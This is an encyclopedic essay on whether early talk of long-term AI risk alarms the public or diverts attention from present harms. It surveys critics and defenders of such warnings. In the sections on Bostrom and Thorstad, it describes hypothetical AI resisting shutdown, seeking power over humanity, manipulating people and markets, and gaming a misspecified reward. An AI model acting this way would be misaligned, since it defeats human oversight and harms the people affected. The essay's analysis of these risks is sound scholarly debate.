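# Whether early attention to long-term AI risks causes unfounded public worry, and how policymakers should order near-term and long-term concerns

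## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two sorts of concern for policymakers. Systems now in use already expose people to fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy. Future systems may one day be more capable than humans and could escape human control. Since about 2014, researchers, companies and governments have disagreed over whether discussing such systems publicly before they exist does harm. Some critics argue that it frightens people without good reason and diverts effort from helping those harmed by existing systems. Defenders of early discussion reply that a technology is easiest to steer while it is new, and that by the time there is clear evidence of the risks, it may be too late to act.

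The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because its main terms are loose and partly because critics run several different complaints together.

### The terms

*Near-term harm* is harm from AI systems in use now or about to be, such as a scam call in a cloned voice, a hiring program that marks down women, or a job lost to software. Some of this harm is well established. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent among the documented misuses, but they found little systematic data on how often these happen or how badly they hurt people.

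*Long-term risk* means possible harm from AI much more capable than any that exists when the term is used. The usual example is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they concluded that the systems of the time could not yet cause this but were improving at some of the necessary capabilities, such as operating autonomously.

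An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war may be one too. Many long-term AI risks are not existential. For example, if very advanced AI put half the workforce out of a job, the harm would be grave, but humanity could recover.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. There is no agreed threshold for either. Bengio and colleagues require AGI to equal or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, and in February 2026 they still called it hypothetical. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes to measure it with the test batteries that psychologists give to people,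 which yield a score from 0 to 100%.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term began in technical papers and its meaning has since shifted. Even a fixed test leaves room for argument, because scores can depend on how the test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which software agents must find their way through unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone who accepts Huang's claim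 has to treat the dangers of AGI as a present concern.

### Four questions inside one distinction

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" would cause trouble even if everybody agreed about AGI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how people who study the ethics and social effects of AI use them, and found four separate questions underneath:

- **Capability.** Does the concern arise from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
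- **Impact.** Do the effects fall on society now or far in the future?
- **Certainty.** How well do people understand the problem, and how much of it is speculation?
- **Extremity.** How large could the harm be?

Each answer is a matter of degree. Writers often switch from one question to another, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. Fraud fits both definitions, because criminals already use AI to commit it and better AI may let them commit much more.

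A concern can also be near-term on one dimension and long-term on another. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how the injustices that present-day algorithms perpetuate might have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. Suppose that banks adopt an ordinary scoring program that wrongly refuses loans to people from certain districts. A family that cannot buy a house has less to leave to its children, who start behind and may stay there, so the gap could outlast the program by decades. The case is near-term in the capability it involves but long-term in its impact. A research funder with separate budgets for "present AI" and "future AI" has no obvious place to put it, and Prunkl and Whittlestone fear that researchers neglect such questions for that reason. They place most of their own work in this area.

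Only capability and impact concern time, while certainty and extremity are closer to motives. A researcher might study biased algorithms because the harm is established, or superintelligence because the harm would be enormous. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the dimensions are related to some extent, since anyone looking for the largest harms usually has to accept some speculation. That is presumably why people still use the two-word shorthand, though it is imprecise enough to mislead even those who know the subject well.

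Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is a 2016 dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni replied with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two researchers who shared Bostrom's concern, pointed out that his argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Etzioni had responded to a claim about how bad the outcome could be with evidence about when it might happen. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem already.

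Some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. Someone who believes that society owes most to its worst-off members will probably work on fairness regardless of the forecasts, while those who expect sudden leaps in capability will find preparation urgent. In 2018, the risk researcher Seth Baum called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". The split is less neat than these names suggest, because people join each camp for different reasons.

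Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing about research agendas, but policymakers face the same difficulty. Advice to "deal with the near-term first" could refer to harms that are already happening, harms that nobody doubts, or harms from AI systems now on sale, and each reading covers a different set of harms.

### How the subject became public

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argues that once engineers build a machine with human-level intelligence, a far more intelligent one would probably follow quickly. Staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources would help that machine achieve almost any final goal, so it would have reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it. The book concludes that people need to work out how to control such a machine before the first one exists. Bostrom gave no date for human-level AI, which might take years or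 centuries. In August the book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

On 24 October 2014, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Elon Musk about AI. Musk answered that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", as Live Science reported in *Elon Musk* (2014). The headline mentioned the threat but not that Musk was guessing. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported the remark quoted in the title along with Musk's call for an international framework to regulate the technology, so public warnings were accompanied by calls for regulation from an early date.

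In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told an interviewer that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution would hold people back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted a dissenter, Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time" and thought full AI would arrive in the next few decades. The article listed the loss of millions of jobs as a worry "in the short term" and Elon Musk's warning of an existential threat as one "in the longer term". Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also voiced concern in January 2015.

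These were individuals speculating about machines that did not exist. By 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT, and the warnings took a more organised form. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

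The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* combines near-term and long-term concerns, so it does not fit the usual picture of two camps. The signatories asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs in the same paragraph as "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. Their proposed remedies include liability for harm caused by AI and watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, both of which would be useful even if no machine ever became superintelligent. A footnote supporting the opening claim that AI poses "profound risks" cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about the harms of large language models.

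The statement of 30 May 2023 was much narrower. In one sentence, its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). According to a short preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

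The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, said in its press release that it was "crucial" to address the harm AI was already doing. The sentence that people signed doesn't mention existing harms such as fraud or bias, so a reader who saw it alone would learn only that eminent scientists feared extinction.

The campaign went further in September 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The call has more than 134,000 signatures.

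### Four claims that critics run together

Objections to all this often come as a single complaint, that premature talk of catastrophe does harm. It contains at least four claims:

- The worry is unfounded: people fear advanced AI more than the evidence warrants.
- Discussion causes the worry: people would fear it less if experts and journalists had kept quiet.
- Discussion distorts policy: governments adopt worse rules, or hold back useful AI, because of it.
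- Discussion takes attention from present harms: money, staff or news coverage that would have gone to them goes elsewhere.

A fear can be out of proportion without researchers having caused it, and films showed rebellious robots long before 2014. If the danger is negligible, the public fears it because of films, and legislators and funders take no notice, then the worry is unfounded but the other three claims are false. A worry can also be well founded when the outcome is uncertain. A one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction would justify considerable alarm, even though the disaster would most likely never happen. So the absence of a feared event does little to show that the fear was unfounded.

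Whether discussing long-term AI risks causes worry is a question of psychology, and the discussion may be justified even if it does. Doctors are right to warn smokers about smoking, even though the warnings frighten them. If the risk from advanced AI is real, lawmakers respond sensibly and work on present harms continues as before, then discussion that makes people anxious has simply informed them. Judging whether a warning caused worry also requires knowing which came first. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and presented the extinction statement as affirming that sentiment. Since the poll came first, the statement cannot have caused that result, though earlier warnings or people's own experience of chatbots might have.

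Attention to long-term AI risks can lead to bad policy even if the public stays calm. Officials might hear about loss of control in a closed briefing, take a genuine danger seriously, and write a rule that burdens hospital software but does not cover the most capable models. That rule would be bad even though it caused no public anxiety and the regulators of discrimination and fraud kept their budgets. Conversely, a frightened electorate might demand a rule that turns out to be sound. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the general difficulty that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. It is related to the older Collingridge dilemma, which concerns any new technology.

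The claim about attention is that work on long-term AI risks can take resources from work on near-term harms. If a regulator with twenty staff moves five of them from discrimination complaints to the study of advanced AI, fewer people handle complaints, even if the risk is real, no one is frightened and no bad rule follows. If parliament paid for five new posts instead, the study would take no one away from complaints. Even when staff are moved, someone still has to judge whether the five do more good in the new job than in the old one.

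Critics combine these claims in different ways. What may be called the public-alarm argument depends on three of them being true together: that discussion causes fear, that the fear is unfounded, and that it leads to bad policy. The distraction argument depends only on the claim about attention and the judgement that present harms deserved that attention more. A person could accept it while believing that superintelligence may well kill everyone.

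## The argument that early attention does harm

The public-alarm and distraction arguments come from groups that agree on little except that early attention does harm. Supporters of faster AI adoption, such as industry scientists and technology-policy institutes, mostly make the public-alarm argument, while critics of the AI companies, who want stricter government regulation of them, mostly make the distraction argument.

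### Alarm that slows useful AI

The best-known remark on the subject came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015, a few months after Musk's and Hawking's warnings, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists might suffer from overpopulation in a few hundred years, he argued, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He saw no path from the software of the day to a hostile machine. Translation programs trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime still translated far worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

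Taken alone, Ng's comparison with a crowded Mars is an argument that early work on long-term risk is a waste of time, and it depends on the danger being that remote. He was still using the comparison in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. A year later he added a claim of harm, telling a Stanford audience that hype about evil AI whitewashes a much more serious issue, the loss of jobs to software (Lynch, 2017). This is the distraction argument, so Ng has argued both that early attention is useless and that it does harm. In *Existential Risk?*, he wrote that the extinction statement of 2023 had not changed his mind, though he respected scientists who had signed it.

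Policy institutes argued that talk of AI risk could lead to bad policy. In June 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2016) compared AI systems to shovels and tractors, and said that slower development would mean slower income growth, slower progress in health care and smaller improvements in all sorts of goods. A month later ITIF warned that the critics' stories might soon be accepted as truth, and that policymakers might then "ratchet back the pace of progress".

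Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, argue that alarm about new technology follows a cycle. At first few people know the tool, so alarmists can make claims the public cannot judge, and they have a reason to exaggerate because alarm attracts funding. Threatened industries join in, journalists find that frightening stories get clicks, and politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft bills. Then people start using the tool, find it useful and stop listening. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the rising stage of this "Tech Panic Cycle" and advised legislators to hold off on rules aimed directly at it until the hysteria passed. Surveys can test one of the model's predictions, that worry falls as people get used to AI. But legislators cannot use the model to recognise a justified fear, because it assumes that the fear always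 turns out to be excessive.

Other versions of the argument don't depend on public fear. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* argues that compliance burdens meant to deal with "unobserved or hypothetical fears" reduce the number of new products and keep small companies out of the field. Its evidence is that France and Germany, under EU digital rules, grew at a quarter of the rate of the United States and China. The comparison proves little, because China was a much poorer country catching up and growth depends on many things besides digital law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, also argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it, and cites Adam Thierer's 2014 attack on policy guided by "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

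In September 2026, the same month he announced that AGI had arrived, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang called AI leaders irresponsible for scaring the public. He put the chance of doomsday at 0% and suspected those who want a slowdown of having ulterior motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also said doom predictions "are hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang has a motive too, since a slowdown would reduce NVIDIA's chip sales.

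### Attention taken from present harms

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the pause letter on 31 March 2023, days after it appeared, although it had cited their *Stochastic Parrots* paper in its support. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it shifts responsibility from the companies that build a system to the system itself. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. Their charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes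 too far, since the letter did raise propaganda and lost jobs, but its main demand concerned future systems.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, organised employees against a military contract when she worked at Google. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she compared the fear of superintelligence to children scaring themselves with ghost stories. She said it distracts people from how a handful of corporations control the technology and decide whom it serves. Geoffrey Hinton had said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed in 2020, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker was stunned that anyone could deny that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them.

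A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* took the same side under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which Price and Connelly (2023) quote in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*. Critics were still making the complaint in September 2026, when Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The historian David C. Brock, cited in Schneier on Security (2023), calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have.

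In September 2025, the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published a more philosophical version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to the prominence of AGI and to the reasoning behind it. They argue that people discussing AGI begin by supposing that such a machine might exist and end up treating its arrival as settled, so governments ask how to align it and no longer ask whether anyone should build it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had earlier made a similar complaint about speculation on nanotechnology.

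Müller and Spielkamp also criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Suppose that a law against discriminatory software would certainly help ten million people, while a research programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If the future could hold ten thousand trillion people, the programme saves ten billion lives on average, a thousand times the number the law helps. That result depends on the one-in-a-million figure, and they point out that such probabilities are personal judgements about events without precedent. The calculation also leaves out rights, and in their view benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of rights. This is a good objection to people who reason that way, but it does not apply to someone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years and fears for the eight billion people already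 alive.

### Too much regulation, or too little

Both camps want less talk of doom, but they would disagree on many bills, because Grady and Castro want legislators to wait while Gebru and colleagues want disclosure rules now. If the public-alarm argument is right, countries where extinction warnings fill the news should end up with too many rules, and useful products should reach them late or never. If the distraction argument is right, they should end up with too few rules on things like hiring software, or with the wrong kind of rules, such as licences for AI developers. The Conversation reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested such licences to the US government, and that a competitor, Emad Mostaque, called them "a kinda moat" because they would keep small rivals out.

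Both errors could occur at once. A legislature might burden the developers of large models with duties while doing nothing about a biased hiring program, and each camp could then claim it had been right.

They also disagree about what counts as alarmism. The doomsayers Grady and Castro describe predict lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation by algorithms and sometimes the end of humanity. Critics of AI companies count most of these as present harms. Ng worries most about the displacement of workers, which is close to the first of the five "myths" that ITIF set out to debunk in 2016, that AI will destroy most jobs.

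*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes both complaints. It argues that longtermists would rather discuss extinction than regulate the AI used in hospitals, public offices and hiring, and that stopping AI because of one remote risk could deprive society of its benefits, including help against pandemics and climate change. CEPS traces the mistake to the discount rate, the percentage by which officials reduce the weight of a future effect for each year of delay. It says longtermists in effect set this rate at zero. At 3% a year, harm a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same harm today, but a catastrophe twenty years away still counts for more than half. Discounting therefore justifies dismissing the risk only if the danger is distant, which Ng also assumed.

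### How talk might do the damage

The distraction argument appears mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, which seldom spell out how talk of one danger makes people neglect another. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it in premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, (c) lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and (d) leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.
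2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They asked whether each effect exists, whether the discussion caused it and whether it would distract anybody, and judged the argument largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so their evidence deserves a close look. The argument's conclusion follows from its premises. As written, though, it needs all four effects, and a critic could make the case with only one. The first premise is entirely factual, as is the causal part of the second. The word "distracts" also implies that the attention belonged elsewhere, a judgement no data can confirm.

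Warnings that AI could end the world are also said to fuel hype and investment, because people conclude that anything so dangerous must be powerful and put money into the companies that build it. Serazio (2026) made this case again in October 2026 in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Swoboda and colleagues cite funding for generative AI of $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the level of 2022. But they find a simpler cause in ChatGPT, which attracted investors and raised fears at the same time, and they add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems. Showing that the warnings mattered would require evidence that investors gave the danger as a reason to buy, or that funding rose after prominent warnings rather than prominent products.

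*Nature*'s editorial extended this argument to governments. It argued that officials who believe AI is all-powerful will want it before their rivals, so they will back their own companies, regulate lightly and build AI weapons that make a catastrophic war more likely. The warnings would then help to cause a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people can discuss existential risk, as papers on AI and biological weapons do, without presenting AI as a machine to build at all costs. That is true of the papers, but the editorial's argument depends on what ministers conclude from them. States also had commercial and military reasons to compete, regardless of the warnings. Cabinet papers in which officials cite the danger as a reason to go faster would be good evidence that the warnings contributed, but none of these critics produces any.

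Critics who allege company influence can point to a plausible motive. Müller and Spielkamp reason that a company risks little by warning of superintelligence. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if it does not, profits will no longer matter. Scientific American goes further and accuses corporate laboratories of misdirecting regulators with pseudoscientific reports. Müller and Spielkamp also trace the funding. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, put $336 million into AI safety research, and its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This establishes access, but not what the adviser recommended or whether Heinrich neglected anything as a result.

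Swoboda and colleagues' reply is uneven. They note, fairly, that many academics with no company to protect signed the extinction statement, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing risks down. They also doubt that frightening the public would be a clever way to avoid regulation. But they rely on anecdotes to show that companies do not steer discussion towards the future, such as Google's chief executive calling the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" in 2024 and taking the feature offline. A company has little choice but to apologise during a scandal, so its submissions to legislatures would be better evidence. A researcher could count how much of each submission concerns future systems and how much concerns products on sale.

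Limited attention is the most convincing of the mechanisms, and Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders must choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so attention concentrates on a few subjects. If extinction becomes a global priority, other subjects get less attention, and regulators write rules for the wrong problem. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might help prevent a runaway system but would hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies.

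Richards and colleagues then claim that attention to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. Limited attention alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because time spent on bias is also time not spent on loss of control. The claim also needs their premise that solving present problems, such as manipulation by AI, reduces the risk of extinction. However, they concede that some research on existential risk brings immediate benefits, including work on detecting manipulative behaviour, and the asymmetry weakens as the amount of such research grows.

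Swoboda and colleagues cite politicians' actions as evidence that long-term AI risks have not distracted them from near-term ones. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He used arguments from both camps, objecting that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models which might do as much harm. The veto is weaker evidence than Swoboda and colleagues suppose, because the legislature had already spent time debating and passing the bill.

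Swoboda and colleagues also cite figures that Erich Grunewald gathered in 2023, which suggest that interest in present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. That talk could still have been a distraction, because interest in present harms might have grown more without it. If a newspaper's AI stories rise from 100 a year to 400, and those on present harms from 60 to 120, coverage of present harms has doubled while its share has halved. Neither change shows how many stories on present harms the paper would have run without the extinction debate. An experiment can get closer to measuring the debate's effect by showing extinction warnings to some people and not to others, as Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have done. In budgets, evidence of distraction would be posts or grants that moved from one subject to the other. Swoboda and colleagues allow for some distraction. They note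 that cleaning a dataset of bias makes sense if discrimination is the worry but may do nothing about existential risk.

Their list omits loss of public trust, which the critics describe in conflicting ways. Lynch, reporting Ng's talk, wrote that AI has an image problem, which suggests that frightened people may turn down useful tools. Gebru and colleagues fear the reverse, that talk of digital minds leads people to trust whatever ChatGPT produces. Experts could also lose the public's trust. In the last stage of Grady and Castro's cycle, people ridicule the old fears, and they may then ignore a later warning that deserves attention. A survey would need separate questions about willingness to use AI, belief in its answers, and confidence in the people who give warnings.

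### Doubts about the catastrophe itself

If advanced AI is not dangerous, the fear is unfounded and the attention is wasted, which would support both camps' arguments. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely, though they do not put the chance at 0%, as Huang does. They expect plenty of warning, because a machine could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and each step towards one would give governments a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could manipulate people and markets to get what it needed, so governments should rely only on chances to intervene before anyone builds one.

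Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the reasoning that leads to catastrophe in the first place. Instrumental convergence is the name for Bostrom's idea that almost any goal would give a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources. Thorstad finds three claims in it, each stronger than the last:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to seek power.
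- They are likely to seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which he thinks its defenders have not established. Money would serve many of his own goals, he says, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

Defenders answer that a machine may lack such values because training often rewards the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts the example but says that no such case comes close to the required scale, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models, he argues, are by contrast able to understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible,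 then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model said no and gave moral reasons. This is the weakest part of his case, since a chat answer shows that a model can recognise a wrong action, while the worry is about what a system does when carrying out a task.

His argument is stronger against a mathematical result that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The proof works by counting ways to assign rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states, in any of which it may stay. In three-quarters of the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, the highest reward is in the room, so a patient agent goes there and avoids shutdown. The general theorem is that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. Turner and colleagues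 conjecture from this that capable agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad raises three difficulties:

- Avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. The theorem defines power as the ability to reach one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that as well.
- Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. By the same counting, most agents would go there and stay, and the danger would have an easy remedy. If a clever agent would see through the trick, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour from the start.
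- Training does not shuffle an agent's values at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the existence of many worse options does not make it likely that he could have turned out to prefer one of them.

If he is right, one of the two central arguments for existential risk from AI remains unproven, and he has argued elsewhere against the other, which holds that AI will improve itself at explosive speed. He wants the case for the danger to be as strong as the political concern it has aroused, and cites Britain's 2023 summit and the bill that Newsom vetoed as signs of that concern. He adds that doubt about the danger may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive, and that it also affects how much priority AI's immediate harms should get.

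But his paper does not show that catastrophe is improbable, and it does not address harm that people do with AI on purpose. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a "rogue human" with AI is far more likely than a rogue AI to cause any given harm, and to cause it much sooner. A government that accepted both arguments would still prepare for very large harms, such as a pathogen designed with AI's help, but would worry more about who can use the technology than about machines that seek power. How far doubts about long-term risks should lower their priority also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad asks for a strong argument from those who raise the alarm, whereas Price and Connelly ask for one from those who dismiss it.

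## The argument for early attention

In medicine and law, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm. Emergency rooms test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas and applies the same reasoning to AI.

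### A low bar for very large harms

Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol agreed at first, but its managers overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious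 accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity.

The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI because it is a rate per flight, and humanity will not get 10 million attempts. Price also admits that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the machine that worries AI researchers. But his rule doesn't depend on either comparison, and it is less demanding than it may seem. It sets a low bar for investigating a danger, not for banning things, much as an emergency room tests everyone with chest pain without operating on all of them.

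Price criticizes *Nature* for dismissing the warnings of leading computer scientists as "fearmongering narratives" in a June 2023 editorial. He argues that the journal could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with the certainty that so large a risk requires, and he calls the dismissal "little short of reckless". He takes no side on whether the scientists are right and grants that major figures can be found on both sides. But he thinks those who want to set the risk aside have more to prove, because their mistake would do more harm. In an earlier version, Price and Connelly urged the journal to reconsider, and in October 2023 *Nature* printed their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

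This is a fair criticism of the editors' confidence. It does not answer their argument about hype and light regulation. Price treats that argument as an attack on the scientists' motives, but it is also a claim about the effects of what the scientists say.

A familiar objection to rules like Price's is that anyone could demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price thinks the objection is reasonable but doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that researchers quote are far from tiny. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. But Price's reply depends on the estimates, and a speaker quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) called them gut feeling.

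### Easy to steer, hard to foresee

Price's rule implies that a grave risk deserves study, but not that the study must begin before the dangerous machine exists. To argue for starting early, defenders of early attention rely on the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's development, people can change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

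Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI already used in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a fault only after it has done serious harm. The dilemma therefore supports prompt attention to near-term harm as well.

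People who cite Collingridge often leave out his remedy. He thought early forecasts of a technology's effects would fail, so he recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. For example, a country that builds many small power stations can change its plans more easily than one that builds three enormous ones. Applied to AI, his advice supports early work on keeping systems and rules easy to change, much more than it supports a plan based on one prediction of how superintelligence would behave.

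Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that a planner who can predict nothing cannot tell how much of it to buy. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He answers that knowledge comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908, and planners can partly foresee the effects of most technologies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing California's bill on catastrophic AI risk. They argue that theory and simulation count as evidence, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. But physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, whereas Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations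 of modern AI as immature.

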